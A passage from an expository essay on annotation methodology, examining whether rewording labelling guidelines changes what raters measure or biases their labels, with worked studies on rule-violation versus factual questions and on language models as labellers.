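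The purpose itself can also be criticized. *Measurement in Science* cites the philosopher Anna Alexandrova's argument that ethical considerations affect whether a measure of well-being is valid, and adds that small changes to a medical questionnaire can significantly harm or benefit patients. Similarly, a developer might treat "safe for most users" and "safe for users with kidney disease" as one construct because few users have kidney disease. Those users could easily state the difference, and it would matter to them. The developer could reply that the labels were never meant for such cases, but only if the assistant doesn't advise people with kidney disease about ibuprofen.

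## What evidence can separate a changed construct from a biased label?

A developer who can explain how two constructs differ has shown only that a rewording could have changed what raters were judging. To find out whether it did, the developer needs to know why the labels changed, which is hard to tell from the labels alone.

### Why the labels are not enough

For an item x, such as the pair of answers about ibuprofen, we can write the share of raters who choose A under wording w as:

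L_w(x) = T_w(x) + b_w(x) + error

As in the earlier formula, T is the share that would choose A if everyone answered the question correctly, and b is the bias of the wording. Hiring more raters reduces the random error but doesn't help separate T from b. With two wordings, the developer has two observed shares and four unknowns, a T and a b for each wording. If the observed share falls by 15 points, T could even have fallen by 40 while a bias in the other direction offset 25 of them. Statisticians call this an identification problem, because more data of the same kind can't solve it. The same problem arises when people who judge whether a rule was broken answer differently from people who judge only the facts.

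The missing information has to come from somewhere else. A developer might assume that two wordings share the same T, find items whose T is already known, compare the labels with another measure, or ask the raters what they were doing.

*Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026) describes an experiment with 104 raters and 30 ambiguous posts about immigration, religion and gender. Before labelling, 60 of the raters discussed their own experience of the topic with a language model and read a summary of what they had said. The other 44 did not. The interviewed raters judged the posts more harmful, with an average of 3.12 on a five-point scale against 2.78 for the others. They may have noticed meanings they would otherwise have missed, which would be closer to a change in what the labels measured, from first impressions to more considered readings. Or they may have guessed that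 the researchers wanted them to find harm, which would be a bias.

Munir and colleagues argue against the second explanation by pointing out that the interviewed raters agreed less with one another. If they had all followed the same hint, their ratings should have moved closer together. This outside evidence is useful but not decisive, because a hint that only some raters followed would also have spread the ratings out.

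### Several wordings for each construct

Instead of comparing one wording with another, a developer can write several for each construct. Suppose the two constructs are which answer is better for patients and which answer the rater would rather receive. The developer writes three questions for each and gives every question to a separate random group of raters. Here are two invented sets of results, showing the share who choose A under each question:

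| | Better for patients | Rather receive |
|---|---|---|
| First result | 0.70, 0.68, 0.72 | 0.40, 0.42, 0.38 |
| Second result | 0.70, 0.45, 0.65 | 0.60, 0.40, 0.68 |

In the first result, questions about the same construct differ by at most 0.04, while the averages for the two constructs are 0.70 and 0.40. This suggests specification, because the quirks of individual wordings should roughly cancel out when averaged within a construct, leaving a gap that comes mostly from T.

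In the second result, the averages are 0.60 and 0.56, but questions that supposedly mean the same thing differ by up to 0.28. With 100 raters per question, chance would rarely produce a difference that large, so the wording of individual questions seems to matter more than the construct. A developer who had written only one question for each construct could have found A 30 points higher for patients (0.70 against 0.40) or 23 points lower (0.45 against 0.68).

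The second result does not show that the two constructs are the same. When paraphrases vary this much, three for each construct give only a rough estimate of the average, so a true gap of 20 points could easily go unnoticed. Adding more wordings would help much more than adding raters.

The first result doesn't prove specification either. If all three questions about what raters would rather receive mention "a responsible person", they share a bias, and their answers will agree very closely.

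The developer has also made a judgement in deciding which questions count as paraphrases. Ghafouri and colleagues reject "Is this response accurate?" and "Is this response accurate and complete?" as a pair because the second adds a criterion. They accept "Rate the harmfulness of this prompt" and "How dangerous is this prompt?", although they note that the two words may have different associations. But an insult can arguably be harmful without being dangerous. If labels differ between these two questions, the difference could be a wording artifact or a sign that the questions measure different things.

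Regrouping the questions after seeing the results can make the second result look like the first. If we put 0.70, 0.65, 0.60 and 0.68 in one group and 0.45 and 0.40 in the other, we seem to have found two distinct constructs. The new grouping might be right, for example if the two low-scoring questions both contain the word "safe" and the others don't. But almost any set of numbers can be split into a high group and a low group, so the developer should choose the groups before collecting labels and test any later regrouping on new wordings.

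In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to this design. They asked 354 people in the United States to rate news articles for four kinds of bias on a scale from 1 to 6. For each kind, they wrote three definitions that described different mechanisms, each in a short and a long version. Linguistic bias, for example, could mean slanted word choice, grammar that distorts who did what, or demeaning labels.

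Ratings for linguistic bias averaged 3.77, 3.40 and 2.97 under these definitions. They averaged 3.50 under the long versions and 3.24 under the short ones. Length made no significant difference for the other three kinds of bias, while the choice of definition made a significant but smaller difference for each. Wessel and colleagues conclude that a definition's content matters more than its level of detail.

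For linguistic bias, this is fairly good evidence of specification. But length had an effect of 0.26 points there, more than the largest gap between definitions of political bias (0.19) or context bias (0.21). Wording meant to preserve the construct can therefore affect ratings as much as changing the construct does elsewhere. The researchers also relied on their own judgment that the longer versions preserved the construct. They avoided adding borderline cases, which might have changed it, but they did add examples, which Halterman and Keith would count as part of the definition. Raters may also have hesitated to accuse an article of using "demeaning labels" because the phrase sounds severe, a bias that the short and long versions would have shared.

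### Items with agreed answers

For some items, nobody seriously disputes the correct label. Suppose answer A is polite and correct, while answer B is rude and names the wrong drug. A should win whether raters judge which answer is better or which they would rather receive. If the share of raters choosing A falls from 98% to 85% after a rewording, a changed construct can't explain the fall, and the new wording has probably confused raters or pushed them towards B.

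Items whose correct label changes with the wording are just as useful. If a developer edits a definition of "protest" to exclude violence, raters should stop labeling a sentence about angry youths smashing windows as a protest, but they should still label a report of a peaceful march as one. If they reject both, the edit has made them more reluctant to call anything a protest.

This test is easy to run, but it works worst on borderline items, where developers most need it. Wessel and colleagues found that, for three of their four kinds of bias, the choice of definition mattered most for articles with ratings near the middle of the scale. Raters are probably hardest to influence on clear items, so a leading question could change many borderline labels without changing any of the clear ones. Borderline items have no agreed answers to compare the labels with.

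Developers often check raters' work against "gold labels", which are agreed answers usually made by experts, but these can also be wrong for the purpose. Researchers interviewed by Harvey and colleagues warned that if gold labels don't represent the whole concept, checks against them will keep missing the same problems. Gold labels made under the old guideline will also make raters who correctly follow the new one look careless.

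Some researchers put agreed items into the guideline itself. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) told people rating harm that asking about the weather in Seattle should score 0 and asking how to traffic children should score 100. Such examples may help raters use the scale in the same way, and so reduce differences like the one between "forbid" and "allow". They don't show whether raters agree about the middle of the scale, where Li and colleagues told them to rate according to their own values.

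### Comparing labels with other things

If two questions measure different constructs, their labels should be related to different outside measures. Suppose a developer asks pharmacists which answers would lead to better health, and asks users how satisfied they were with the answers they received. If labels from "Which is better?" match the pharmacists' judgements more closely, and labels from "Which would you rather receive?" match the users' satisfaction more closely, the two questions probably measure different constructs. A wording that merely distorted the labels would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

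Harvey and colleagues apply several such comparisons from measurement theory to annotation. Labels have *convergent validity* if they agree with other valid measures of related concepts, and *predictive validity* if they predict the outcomes they should. They lack *discriminant validity* if they are too closely related to things they are not supposed to measure.

Discriminant validity is especially useful for detecting hints. Take the guideline that says, "We have worked hard to make our new assistant more cautious." For a random half of the pairs, the developer could tell raters which answer came from the new assistant. Raters who have only learned to value caution should choose the new assistant's answers equally often in both halves. If they choose them more often when they know the source, they are probably trying to please the developer.

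To test convergent validity, a developer needs another trustworthy measure to compare against. Harvey and colleagues think that existing datasets seldom provide one, because so few define their concepts clearly. They cite a review of negation datasets in which a third had no annotation guidelines. Even when researchers collect both measures themselves, a difference between them doesn't show which one is biased. *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations* (2023) compared labels for 1,200 links between pieces of text, collected through two tasks. The researchers did not assume that either task produced the correct labels, and measured the biases of both.

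Predictive validity depends on choosing the right outcome. Harvey and colleagues describe a project in which raters marked people's emotions at particular moments in videos of their faces. The team judged the labels partly by whether a model could tell if someone was generally sad, which is a much broader question. For discriminant validity, the developer must know which features should be irrelevant. When raters start to prefer longer answers after a rewording, the preference is a bias if the extra length is padding, but it may be correct if the extra length adds useful detail.

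Correlations also can't reveal a bias that shifts every score by the same amount. If a new wording makes raters score every answer ten points more harmful, the scores' correlations with everything else will not change.

Agreement between raters is much easier to calculate than these other kinds of evidence, but teams can damage their labels by pursuing it. One of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees had worked on a project that looked for gender stereotypes in trial transcripts. Her team found it hard to agree on how often to count a remark when speakers kept interrupting one another, so they decided to label longer passages, which they expected to increase agreement. As a result, a passage with three references to a woman wanting sex counted only once. The interviewee pointed out that a remark made five times affects listeners more than one made once. The edit was meant to improve reliability,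 and it did so by changing the construct.

### When raters contradict themselves

A developer can also check whether each rater answers consistently. If the same person answers two equivalent questions differently, something other than the construct affected at least one answer.

Raters often contradict themselves even when the wording stays the same. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) had 16 people label 200 pieces of text for four tasks, such as spotting offensive language, and then label them again two weeks later. On average, they repeated their earlier label 74% of the time. This rate is probably lower than usual, because the study was small and used items that earlier raters had disagreed about. Still, if a developer rewords a guideline and a quarter of raters change their answers, the new wording may not be the cause. A fair comparison needs a second group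 that answers the original question twice.

Having raters label the same items again might also show why they disagree, since people should repeat answers that come from their values more often than answers to unclear questions. Abercrombie and colleagues tested this and could not confirm it. Two specialists classified the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but they often disagreed with each other, and their classifications did not match the patterns of agreement.

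Ghafouri and colleagues use self-contradiction to divide responses into four types:

- A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no real preference and answers only because the task requires it.
- A *constructed preference* is one that the rater puts together on the spot from whatever seems important at that moment.
- A *measurement artifact* comes from a fault in the procedure, such as a rater misunderstanding the task.
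- A *genuine preference* is based on the rater's own values or tastes, though it may not be fully settled.

They argue that these types need different treatment and that a more flexible model of noise would make them harder to tell apart. For example, a developer might discard non-attitudes but should fix the question when the answers are artifacts.

They first looked at PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI responses, and found 44 cases in which the same person scored identical responses at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One rater gave the same polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the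 other.

The classification depended heavily on the researchers' own reading of each exchange. They treated changing scores for greetings as non-attitudes because they could not think of a reason why anyone would have a stable preference among greetings. But a rater might have had a reason to change a score, such as getting bored with the same greeting. It is also unclear how common inconsistency is in PRISM. Ghafouri and colleagues report that raters scored 19.9% of similar pairs inconsistently, but report 54.9% in a later check with the same similarity threshold.

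Their second dataset was PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts. They used embeddings, a language model's numerical representations of sentences, to find seven pairs of similar prompts, and one researcher judged three of the pairs equivalent. For these three pairs, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

| Subject of the two prompts | Average ratings | Raters differing by more than 30 points |
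|---|---|---|
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Finding security weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |

Only the reactor prompts had clearly different averages. Many people rated the two app prompts very differently, but the differences went about equally in both directions, so the wording did not shift ratings towards a particular answer. These differences could be the ordinary instability that Abercrombie and colleagues found, but nobody rated the same PluriHarms prompt twice, so there is no baseline to compare them with.

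The pairs are not obviously equivalent either. One of the Goldman Sachs prompts asks which degrees are common among senior executives, and the other asks where the chief executive went to college. Both are harmless, but they are different questions. The reactor prompts are closer in meaning, but one mentions ignoring alarms and the other mentions maximizing power output, which may sound less like sabotage. Embeddings can't settle such doubts. Even the researcher judged that four of the seven pairs picked out using embeddings were not equivalent. In one of those pairs, one prompt asked about gaining the trust of children under 12 and the other about gaining the trust of teenagers.

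More importantly for guidelines, these comparisons vary the prompt being rated (x) and keep the instructions for rating it (w) the same. They show that harm ratings can be unstable, which should worry anyone who trains a reward model on them, but they don't show that rewording a guideline biases labels. In a small follow-up survey of 15 people, the researchers also changed a question from how much people liked an answer to how much they preferred it, but the results they report are for two pairs of reworded prompts.

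The paper's best-known result is that removing the more inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistency here means how much a rater's scores varied among prompts on the same theme, such as child harm, compared with the variation in a random set of that rater's scores. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority view. Using only the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict for 17 of the 150 prompts, or about 11%, and using only the less consistent half changed it for 11. The published figure apparently adds the two counts together, since 28 out of 150 is nearly 19%.

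The more consistent half also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgements make the overall ratings more permissive. But Li and colleagues wrote the prompts to range from harmless to very harmful, so two prompts on one theme may deserve very different scores. Someone who rates everything about children as dangerous will look consistent, while someone who reads each prompt closely may not. The flipped verdicts therefore show that it matters which raters a developer keeps, but not that the discarded raters were worse.

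Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that raters who understand "helpful" differently can all pass every consistency check, as long as each sticks to one meaning. To detect these differences, a developer has to compare raters with one another.

### Do different groups read a guideline the same way?

A question has *measurement invariance* if it works the same way for different groups. The usual test looks for *differential item functioning*, which occurs when people in two groups answer a question differently despite having the same level of what it is meant to measure. For instance, two pupils may be equally good at maths, but only one may know enough about baseball to understand a question about batting averages.

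To test a guideline, a developer could match raters from two groups who label most items alike, then check whether their labels differ under a particular wording. This takes many labels and assumes the items used for matching are fair. If a wording affects one group in the same way on every item, the matching hides the effect.

Thorn Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining*, showed, without matching raters in this way, that the gap between groups can depend on the guideline. They had 1,013 Americans judge whether sentences about cloning and the minimum wage contained arguments. The raters were split roughly equally among liberal women, liberal men, conservative women and conservative men. Each followed one of four guidelines based on earlier projects. The least demanding guideline accepted opinionated claims, and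 the most demanding also required evidence. Each of the 600 sentences got one label from each group under each guideline.

Under the least demanding guideline, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they found an argument. Under the other three, men and women differed, and so did liberals and conservatives. Conservative men found more arguments than any other group. Every group judged the same sentences, and the guidelines told them what to count, so their opinions about cloning should not have mattered. At least one group must have understood or applied the guidelines differently from another.

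Agreement between groups was low under the first guideline too, so that guideline was not necessarily better. A developer who compared only the totals would have missed the disagreement, because two groups can each find arguments in 60 of 100 sentences and still choose different sentences.

We can't tell from the experiment whether the definition or the wording caused the gaps, because the guidelines differed in both. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues suggest that it might matter whether a guideline tells raters what to do or what not to do, but they left this for a more carefully controlled study. A developer could test it by writing the same demand for evidence both ways. If the gap between liberals and conservatives changed, wording would be the more likely cause.

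Gaps between groups' ratings are harder to interpret when raters are supposed to give their own views. Li and colleagues found that people who had experienced more toxic behaviour online tended to rate prompts as more harmful. These raters may see dangers that other people miss, or they may use the upper end of the scale more readily. The first is a real difference in judgement that a developer might want to keep.

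### Asking the raters

The most direct approach is to ask raters what they thought the question meant, which vote counts can't reveal. Suppose someone who answered "Which would you rather receive?" explains, "I chose the cautious one because I don't know how healthy this person's kidneys are." That rater was evidently thinking about a stranger, so their label doesn't measure what they would like to receive.

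Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 raters, but only as part of their most thorough set of checks, which they estimate would add at least 50% to the cost of labelling. Talking to a few raters during a pilot would cost much less and might reveal that they disagree about the task.

But people don't always know what influenced them. In Holmes and colleagues' experiment on girls, boys and maths, the wording had a larger effect on participants who did not mention it as an influence. The study procedure can also shape people's explanations. After the interviews in Munir and colleagues' study, raters who had not been chosen for their experience of a topic mentioned their own lives much more often when they explained their labels. They may have relied on that experience, but they may also have mentioned it because the researchers had just asked them about it.

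A developer can also show raters both wordings with the answers they gave to each. A rater who chose the blunt answer as "better" and the cautious one as the answer they would rather receive may stand by both, while a rater who chose different answers for "better" and "less bad" may decide that one of the answers was a mistake. Keeping both answers may suggest that the rater was judging two constructs, and withdrawing one may suggest bias, but neither reaction is conclusive.

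Whether people keep different answers after seeing both wordings doesn't reliably show whether the construct changed or the labels are biased. In McKenzie and colleagues' experiment, many people kept different ratings for "85% lean" and "15% fat" beef after seeing the descriptions together, although the beef was the same. Others may withdraw an answer just to seem consistent. Seeing both questions may also lead people to think that the developer expects two different answers. Wessel and colleagues gave each rater only one definition of each kind of bias because raters who could compare definitions might have rated the articles differently. A developer can avoid part of this problem by collecting the main labels from separate groups before showing anyone both wordings.

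Raters' explanations of their two answers are more useful than whether they keep them. A rater who says "I'd want the blunt answer myself, but I wouldn't give it to a stranger" is describing a difference between two constructs, while one who says "The word 'bad' made me look for mistakes" is describing an influence on how they judged a single construct.

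## Is asking whether a rule was broken a different question from asking about the facts?

Suppose the manager of an apartment building bans dogs that are large, badly groomed or aggressive, and wants a model that can recognise banned dogs in photographs. Raters could mark which of the three features each dog in the training photographs has and let a computer apply the ban, or they could read the ban and say whether each dog breaks it. Both methods should give the same labels, since the ban depends only on the three features.

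Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, asked both questions and got different labels. The labels date from 2020 to 2022 and the models are now very old, but the study is still a good case for testing the criteria discussed so far, because an explicit rule connects the two questions. By contrast, nobody can say exactly how answers to "Which is better?" and "Which would you rather receive?" should be related.

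### Four rules and two questions

Balagopalan and colleagues wrote four simple rules with three features each. An item breaks a rule if it has any of the three.

| Setting | Features that break the rule | Extra violations under the factual question |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing at an office or school | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt | Under 8 points |
| School meals | High sugar content; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
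| Dogs in apartments | Large; not well groomed; appears aggressive | 15 to 20 points |
| Comments on a forum | Negative remarks about traits such as race or religion; threats; obscene language | Under 8 points |

Each setting had 2,000 photographs or comments, and 20 raters labelled each item under each question. For the factual question, one group marked each of three features as present or absent without seeing the rule, and the researchers counted a violation if a rater marked any of them as present. For the rule question, another group read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer. Nobody answered both questions for the same setting.

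The factual question produced more violations in all four settings. Ignoring direction, the share of raters who found a violation differed between the groups by an average of about 10 points for clothing and comments and 20 for meals and dogs. These averages overstate the effect, because two groups of 20 raters would rarely give the same share even if they answered the same question. Chance alone would produce an average difference of about 8 points on items that a tenth of raters consider violations, and about 13 points on items that split raters evenly. The figures in the table are a better guide, because chance differences in opposite directions cancel out in them.

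The researchers also compared the two groups' labels item by item. The labels differed significantly for 37.8% of meals, and for 63% of the meals whose features the raters had disagreed about. They differed significantly for only 3.5% of comments, which is no more than chance could produce, since a test of this kind can give a significant result for up to 5% of items even when there is no real difference. Comments still showed a small overall shift, but the strong evidence comes from the meals and dogs.

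### Explanations that the researchers checked

Raters who answered the factual question might simply have lacked context. An outfit may show a lot of skin for an office but not for a night out. To check this, Balagopalan and colleagues gave a third group the factual question with some information about the setting. For example, they told these raters that the aim was to find out whether clothes could be worn in an office or school, or whether dogs would be out of place in small indoor spaces.

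The gap between the factual and rule questions remained. The added context did not significantly change the factual labels for meals and dogs. For comments, the context was whether a comment was "respectful", and the share of items with significantly different labels rose from about 4% to 10%. Perhaps the word made raters look harder for insults.

This rules out the simplest explanation, that one group knew the setting and the other didn't. But the groups still had different information, because the third group did not know that a single feature would be enough to break a rule.

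The researchers ran two smaller checks on a sample of the items. In the first, they asked whether an item complied with the rule instead of whether it broke the rule, which made no significant difference. The gap therefore doesn't seem to be an ordinary effect of positive and negative wording, like the one between "forbid" and "allow". In the second, raters who knew the rule judged the features either before or after saying whether the item broke it. The order didn't significantly change the number of violations.

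The second check also helps with a problem in the design, which gave raters who answered the factual question three chances to record a violation and those who answered the rule question only one. Suppose a rater wrongly says "yes" to 5% of questions about items that have none of the banned features. One question would then produce false violations for 5% of these items, and three would produce them for about 14% if the mistakes were independent. Dividing a judgement into parts can change its accuracy in other ways too. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026), language models were 7 to 16 points more accurate on one dataset when they judged whole answers rather than parts, but judging parts worked better on another dataset.

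Extra chances to make a mistake probably don't explain most of the gap between the factual and rule questions. If they did, we would expect raters who knew the rule to find more violations after going through the features one by one, and they did not. These raters also marked 11 of the 12 features less often than the factual group did. However, they marked the features as reasons for their verdict, so someone who had decided that a largish dog didn't break the rule could hardly mark it as large.

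The researchers also filled the groups one after another instead of assigning raters at random. They report that demographic differences do not explain the gap, but the groups may have differed in ways nobody recorded.

### Why the gap looks like bias

If a rater says a dog is large, the rule implies that it is banned, and if the rater says it isn't banned, the rule implies that it isn't large. The two methods are therefore logically equivalent, and description invariance requires the same answer under both, which is why Balagopalan and colleagues call their result surprising.

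The subjectivity of "large" can't explain the gap by itself either. Raters will disagree about which dogs are large, but if the factual and rule groups used the word in the same way, about the same share of each group should call a given dog large.

A rule's purpose can affect what its words cover. Waldon, Condoravdi and colleagues, in *On the context dependence of artifact noun interpretation*, asked 200 people which objects would violate rules such as a ban on electronic devices in a theatre. Participants were most likely to choose a flashlight when they read that the managers were worried about distracting light. They almost never chose a candle, which also gives off light but clearly isn't an electronic device. Knowing the purpose usually had more effect on borderline objects than on clear ones, with exceptions such as the boombox, which participants chose more often when the managers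 were worried about noise than when they were worried about light.

Raters who read the ban on dogs might likewise have taken "large" to mean "too large for an apartment". That would be a different construct, but it doesn't fit the results well. A dog can be too large for an apartment without being large for a dog, so these raters should have found more violations, but they found fewer. Telling the factual group about small indoor spaces also didn't significantly change their labels.

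### Why it looks like a different construct

A rater who says that a dog breaks a rule is accusing its owner of something, and may want to be surer first. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that a wrong verdict could harm someone, unlike a factual mistake, which only misdescribes the world. They found that raters asked about the rule often judged that close cases did not break it.

We can describe this with a standard rule for decisions under uncertainty. Suppose a rater wants to keep the expected cost of mistakes as low as possible. The rater should then report a violation only if

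p > F / (F + M)

where p is the probability that the item has a banned feature, F is the cost of a false accusation and M is the cost of missing a violation. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%. If a false accusation is three times as bad, it is 75%. A rater who is 60% sure that a dog counts as large should then mark it as large when only describing it, but should not report a violation.

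Suppose that 50 out of 100 raters are more than 75% sure that the dog is large, 20 are between 50% and 75% sure, and the rest are less sure. The factual question would give 70 violations and the rule question 50, although both groups hold the same views about the dog. These invented numbers produce a gap as big as the real one for meals and dogs.

In *Excuse Validation*, Turri and Blouw found that people avoid saying that someone broke a rule when it might sound like unfair blame. In one of their stories, Doreen drives at 60 miles per hour where the limit is 55, because her speedometer is faulty. Only 56% of people who read this or a similar story said that the person broke the rules. In another group, 91% chose "unintentionally broke the rules" over the option that the person did not break them. It seems that many people who answer "no" to the plain question know that the person broke a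 rule but don't want to blame them.

If raters treat dogs and meals this way, some of their answers are literally wrong. They say "no violation" when they mean "nobody should get into trouble for this". Such labels would mislead a manager who wants to know which dogs the ban covers, but would be useful to one who wants to know which owners deserve a warning.

Doreen's case differs from the photographs because her speed isn't in doubt and she has a good excuse. In another of Turri and Blouw's experiments, a chess player took 45 seconds over a move when the limit was 30. When given no details of an excuse, all but 2 of 95 people said he broke the rules. People are therefore willing to report some violations. They seem reluctant only when there is an excuse or, perhaps, a vague word such as "large".

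Human raters may also be more lenient than language models. In *The Culture Within* (2026), people accepted 59% of AI responses as fitting a documented norm, while two language models accepted about 49%. This only weakly supports the idea that raters give the benefit of the doubt, because the study used three annotators and did not compare different questions.

The pattern across the four settings fits the accusation explanation less well. The gap was large for meals and small for clothes and comments, even though judging someone's clothes or comment seems a more direct accusation than judging a plate of food. The settings also differed in how hard the features were to judge. Raters can't easily see from a photograph how much sugar a meal contains, so they may have had more doubts to resolve. We can't tell from this comparison how much the reluctance to accuse contributed to the gap.

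Raters aren't always more lenient when they think about rules. Garcia, Chen and Gordon (2014), in *The letter versus the spirit of the law*, found that people can consider someone culpable for violating the spirit of a law without technically breaking it. A rater might say that a cruel comment breaks the forum's rule even though it contains no threat, obscenity or remark about a sensitive trait. The checklist would miss that comment, so for a rule of this kind, asking about the facts could produce fewer violation labels than asking whether the rule was broken.

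Asking raters to compare items would remove the effect of a higher cut-off, since someone can say which of two dogs breaks the ban more clearly without deciding whether either breaks it. Tanswell, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative judgement for experimental philosophy*, asked people which of two objects was the better example of a vehicle, the worse violation of a sign reading "no vehicles in the park", or the bigger nuisance in a park. Both the meaning of the words and the intention behind the sign influenced judgements about violations. Describing something and judging it under a rule can therefore differ by more than a cut-off, and this difference may also affect preference labels that rank responses.

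### What the criteria say about the dogs

Only logical equivalence gives a clear result. By that standard, the gap is framing bias, although we can't tell which question caused it. Information equivalence is stricter and harder to apply, because a rater who reads the word "violation" learns that somebody may face consequences. The rater could then reasonably answer more cautiously, but the manager still wouldn't know which labels to use.

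The designer's intent doesn't determine which guideline biases the labels either. A manager who asks about features because that seems more objective probably doesn't mean to make the model stricter than human judges, so the extra violations would be an unintended effect of that guideline. But another manager might want the ban applied strictly and be just as surprised when raters who read it let doubtful dogs pass. In that case, the same gap would be an unintended effect of asking whether the rule was broken.

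The justification test requires a difference between the constructs that matters to whoever uses the labels. One such difference here is that a dog may be large without being so clearly large that its owner should have to move out. This matters to the owner and to a manager who has to defend the decision, so specification is a possible explanation. Saying only that "large" means one thing in a list and another in a rule would not be enough.

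The evidence doesn't yet show whether raters were using this higher standard. A developer could test this by adding the answer "breaks the rule, but only just" to the rule question. If many raters chose it for the doubtful dogs, and the total number of violations, including these, rose to match the factual labels, the raters had probably been avoiding an accusation. The developer could also vary the penalty, telling some raters that owners who break the rule will get a reminder and others that those owners will have to leave. If the second group reported fewer violations, the likely reason would be the greater harm of a false accusation.

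A third experiment would replace "large" with "over 25 kilograms" and give raters each dog's weight. If the gap for size disappeared, it would have depended on the vagueness of "large", which the original rule left undefined and the two groups interpreted differently. Balagopalan and colleagues also call for experiments that vary how subjective the features are.

Their results don't fully support their description of judging violations as a holistic process that can't be neatly divided into finding facts and applying a rule. If raters only use a higher cut-off when judging violations, the process can be divided into estimating the facts and deciding how sure to be. Their stronger evidence is that disagreement about the features did not translate neatly into disagreement about violations, so lowering every factual score by the same amount would not reproduce the violation labels.

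Some factual questions are much easier to tell apart from normative ones. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) gave six language models 697 scenarios about two equally qualified people from different demographic groups, and asked who was likely to get an outcome such as a job interview and who should get it. The two questions obviously measure different things, because discrimination can make one candidate unlikely to get an interview that both deserve equally.

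Even when two questions measure different constructs, other differences between them can bias the labels. In some scenarios, the question about who should be chosen also told the model to select one person, which complicated the comparison. The researchers measured how much more often a model treated the two people equally when deciding than when predicting. For GPT-5.5, the average difference was −0.14 with the extra instruction and +0.02 without it.

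### What are the labels for?

Balagopalan and colleagues trained one set of models on the factual labels and another on the rule labels, then tested how well both predicted answers to the rule question. The models trained on factual labels were less accurate and reported more false violations. The loss in accuracy was about as large as the loss from adding 20% to 40% random noise to the labels or removing 50% to 95% of the data. For comments, switching to rule labels improved accuracy by 5.5%, while using a larger model with factual labels improved it by only 2.1%. However, the effect of the labels on comments was not significant in every test.

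These results show that the choice of question can matter a great deal, but not which question is correct. The models trained on rule labels had an advantage because the researchers tested every model against rule labels. If they had tested how well the models found large dogs, those trained on factual labels would probably have done better.

The researchers defend their choice by pointing out that such automated systems are supposed to reproduce people's judgements. This argument is convincing if the manager wants to automate the decisions of a residents' committee that gives owners the benefit of the doubt. In that case, the factual labels are biased, and a model trained on them would turn away dogs that the committee would have let in. But the rule labels are a good substitute only if the raters judge as the committee would, and workers recruited online may not.

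But suppose a city council wants to count the large dogs living in apartments so that it can plan parks. No one is accused of anything, so a reluctance to accuse would only make the count too low. The factual question is the right one here, and the same difference of 15 to 20 points would be bias in the labels from the question about rule-breaking.

A school that bans a dangerous ingredient does want a verdict on each meal, but missing a violation is worse than rejecting a safe meal. In the formula above, if M is four times F, the school should reject any meal with more than a 20% chance of containing the ingredient. Raters who give the cook the benefit of the doubt would be answering the right question but using too high a cut-off. The school should state the cut-off in the guideline, because neither "Does it contain the ingredient?" nor "Does it break the rule?" makes it clear.

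The developer of an AI assistant faces the same choice when labelling the blunt answer about ibuprofen. Raters could mark whether it suggests a particular painkiller and whether it refers the user to a professional, or they could say whether it breaks a policy on medical advice. Ruggeri and colleagues' method resembles asking about the facts, because raters record the relevant statements and a fixed table assigns the category. The developer could then change the policy without collecting new labels, but the resulting categories may be stricter than those people would choose if they had to say that the answer broke the policy.

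## Does the distinction hold when a language model gives the labels?

A developer with thousands of answers about ibuprofen may have a language model label them instead of hiring raters. Much preference data and evaluation now comes from language models that label each response according to a rubric, a written list of criteria. The rubric is part of the prompt, which is all the text the model receives, including the response and the format for the label. Rewording the prompt often changes the labels, as rewording a guideline does with human raters.

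### What is different about a model?

For many tasks, specification and framing bias mean the same for a model as for human annotators. If a policy forbids recommending a particular painkiller, whether an answer breaks it doesn't depend on who labels it. If a model stands in for patients and the labels should record what they prefer, the correct label still depends on the patients, so a rewording that affects only the model makes the labels better or worse without changing what they measure.

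Questions about the rater's own preferences are harder to interpret when the rater is a model. A nurse can say which answer she would rather receive, because she might need the medical advice one day. A model will never need it, so although it will still pick an answer, the question doesn't specify whose preference it should imitate.

Paraphrases also cost very little to test on a language model, so researchers can run comparisons too large for a study with human annotators. For *Much Ado about Prompting*, Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) made about 703,000 labelling requests in two weeks, covering 1,182 combinations of model, task and prompt.

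A model also usually has to label difficult cases without clarification, whereas OpenAI's contractors could ask the researchers about them. If a term in the guidelines is unclear, the model picks a meaning, and the developer may never learn that the term was unclear. Human raters who have to guess may disagree, which warns the researcher of a conceptualization error, but a model may use the same meaning every time.

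A language model learns the usual meanings of words like "riot" and "helpful" before it is given a rubric, and it may apply those meanings instead of the rubric's definitions. Human annotators do this too, but a researcher can train them and discuss the problem with them.

### Does a model use the definition it receives?

Halterman and Keith raised this worry in *Codebook LLMs*. Their codebook for political violence in Pakistan counts a violent crowd as a riot, but generally puts clashes with the police in a separate category, "violent political demonstration". An angry mob beating up police officers is therefore not a riot under this codebook, though most people would call it one. A model that labels it a riot may be using the ordinary meaning of the word, even though it was given the codebook's definition.

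In one study, four open models had trouble following three codebooks. Further training on examples labelled by people improved performance by up to 55%. But these were small models from 2024, so their failures are weak evidence of what the best models can do now.

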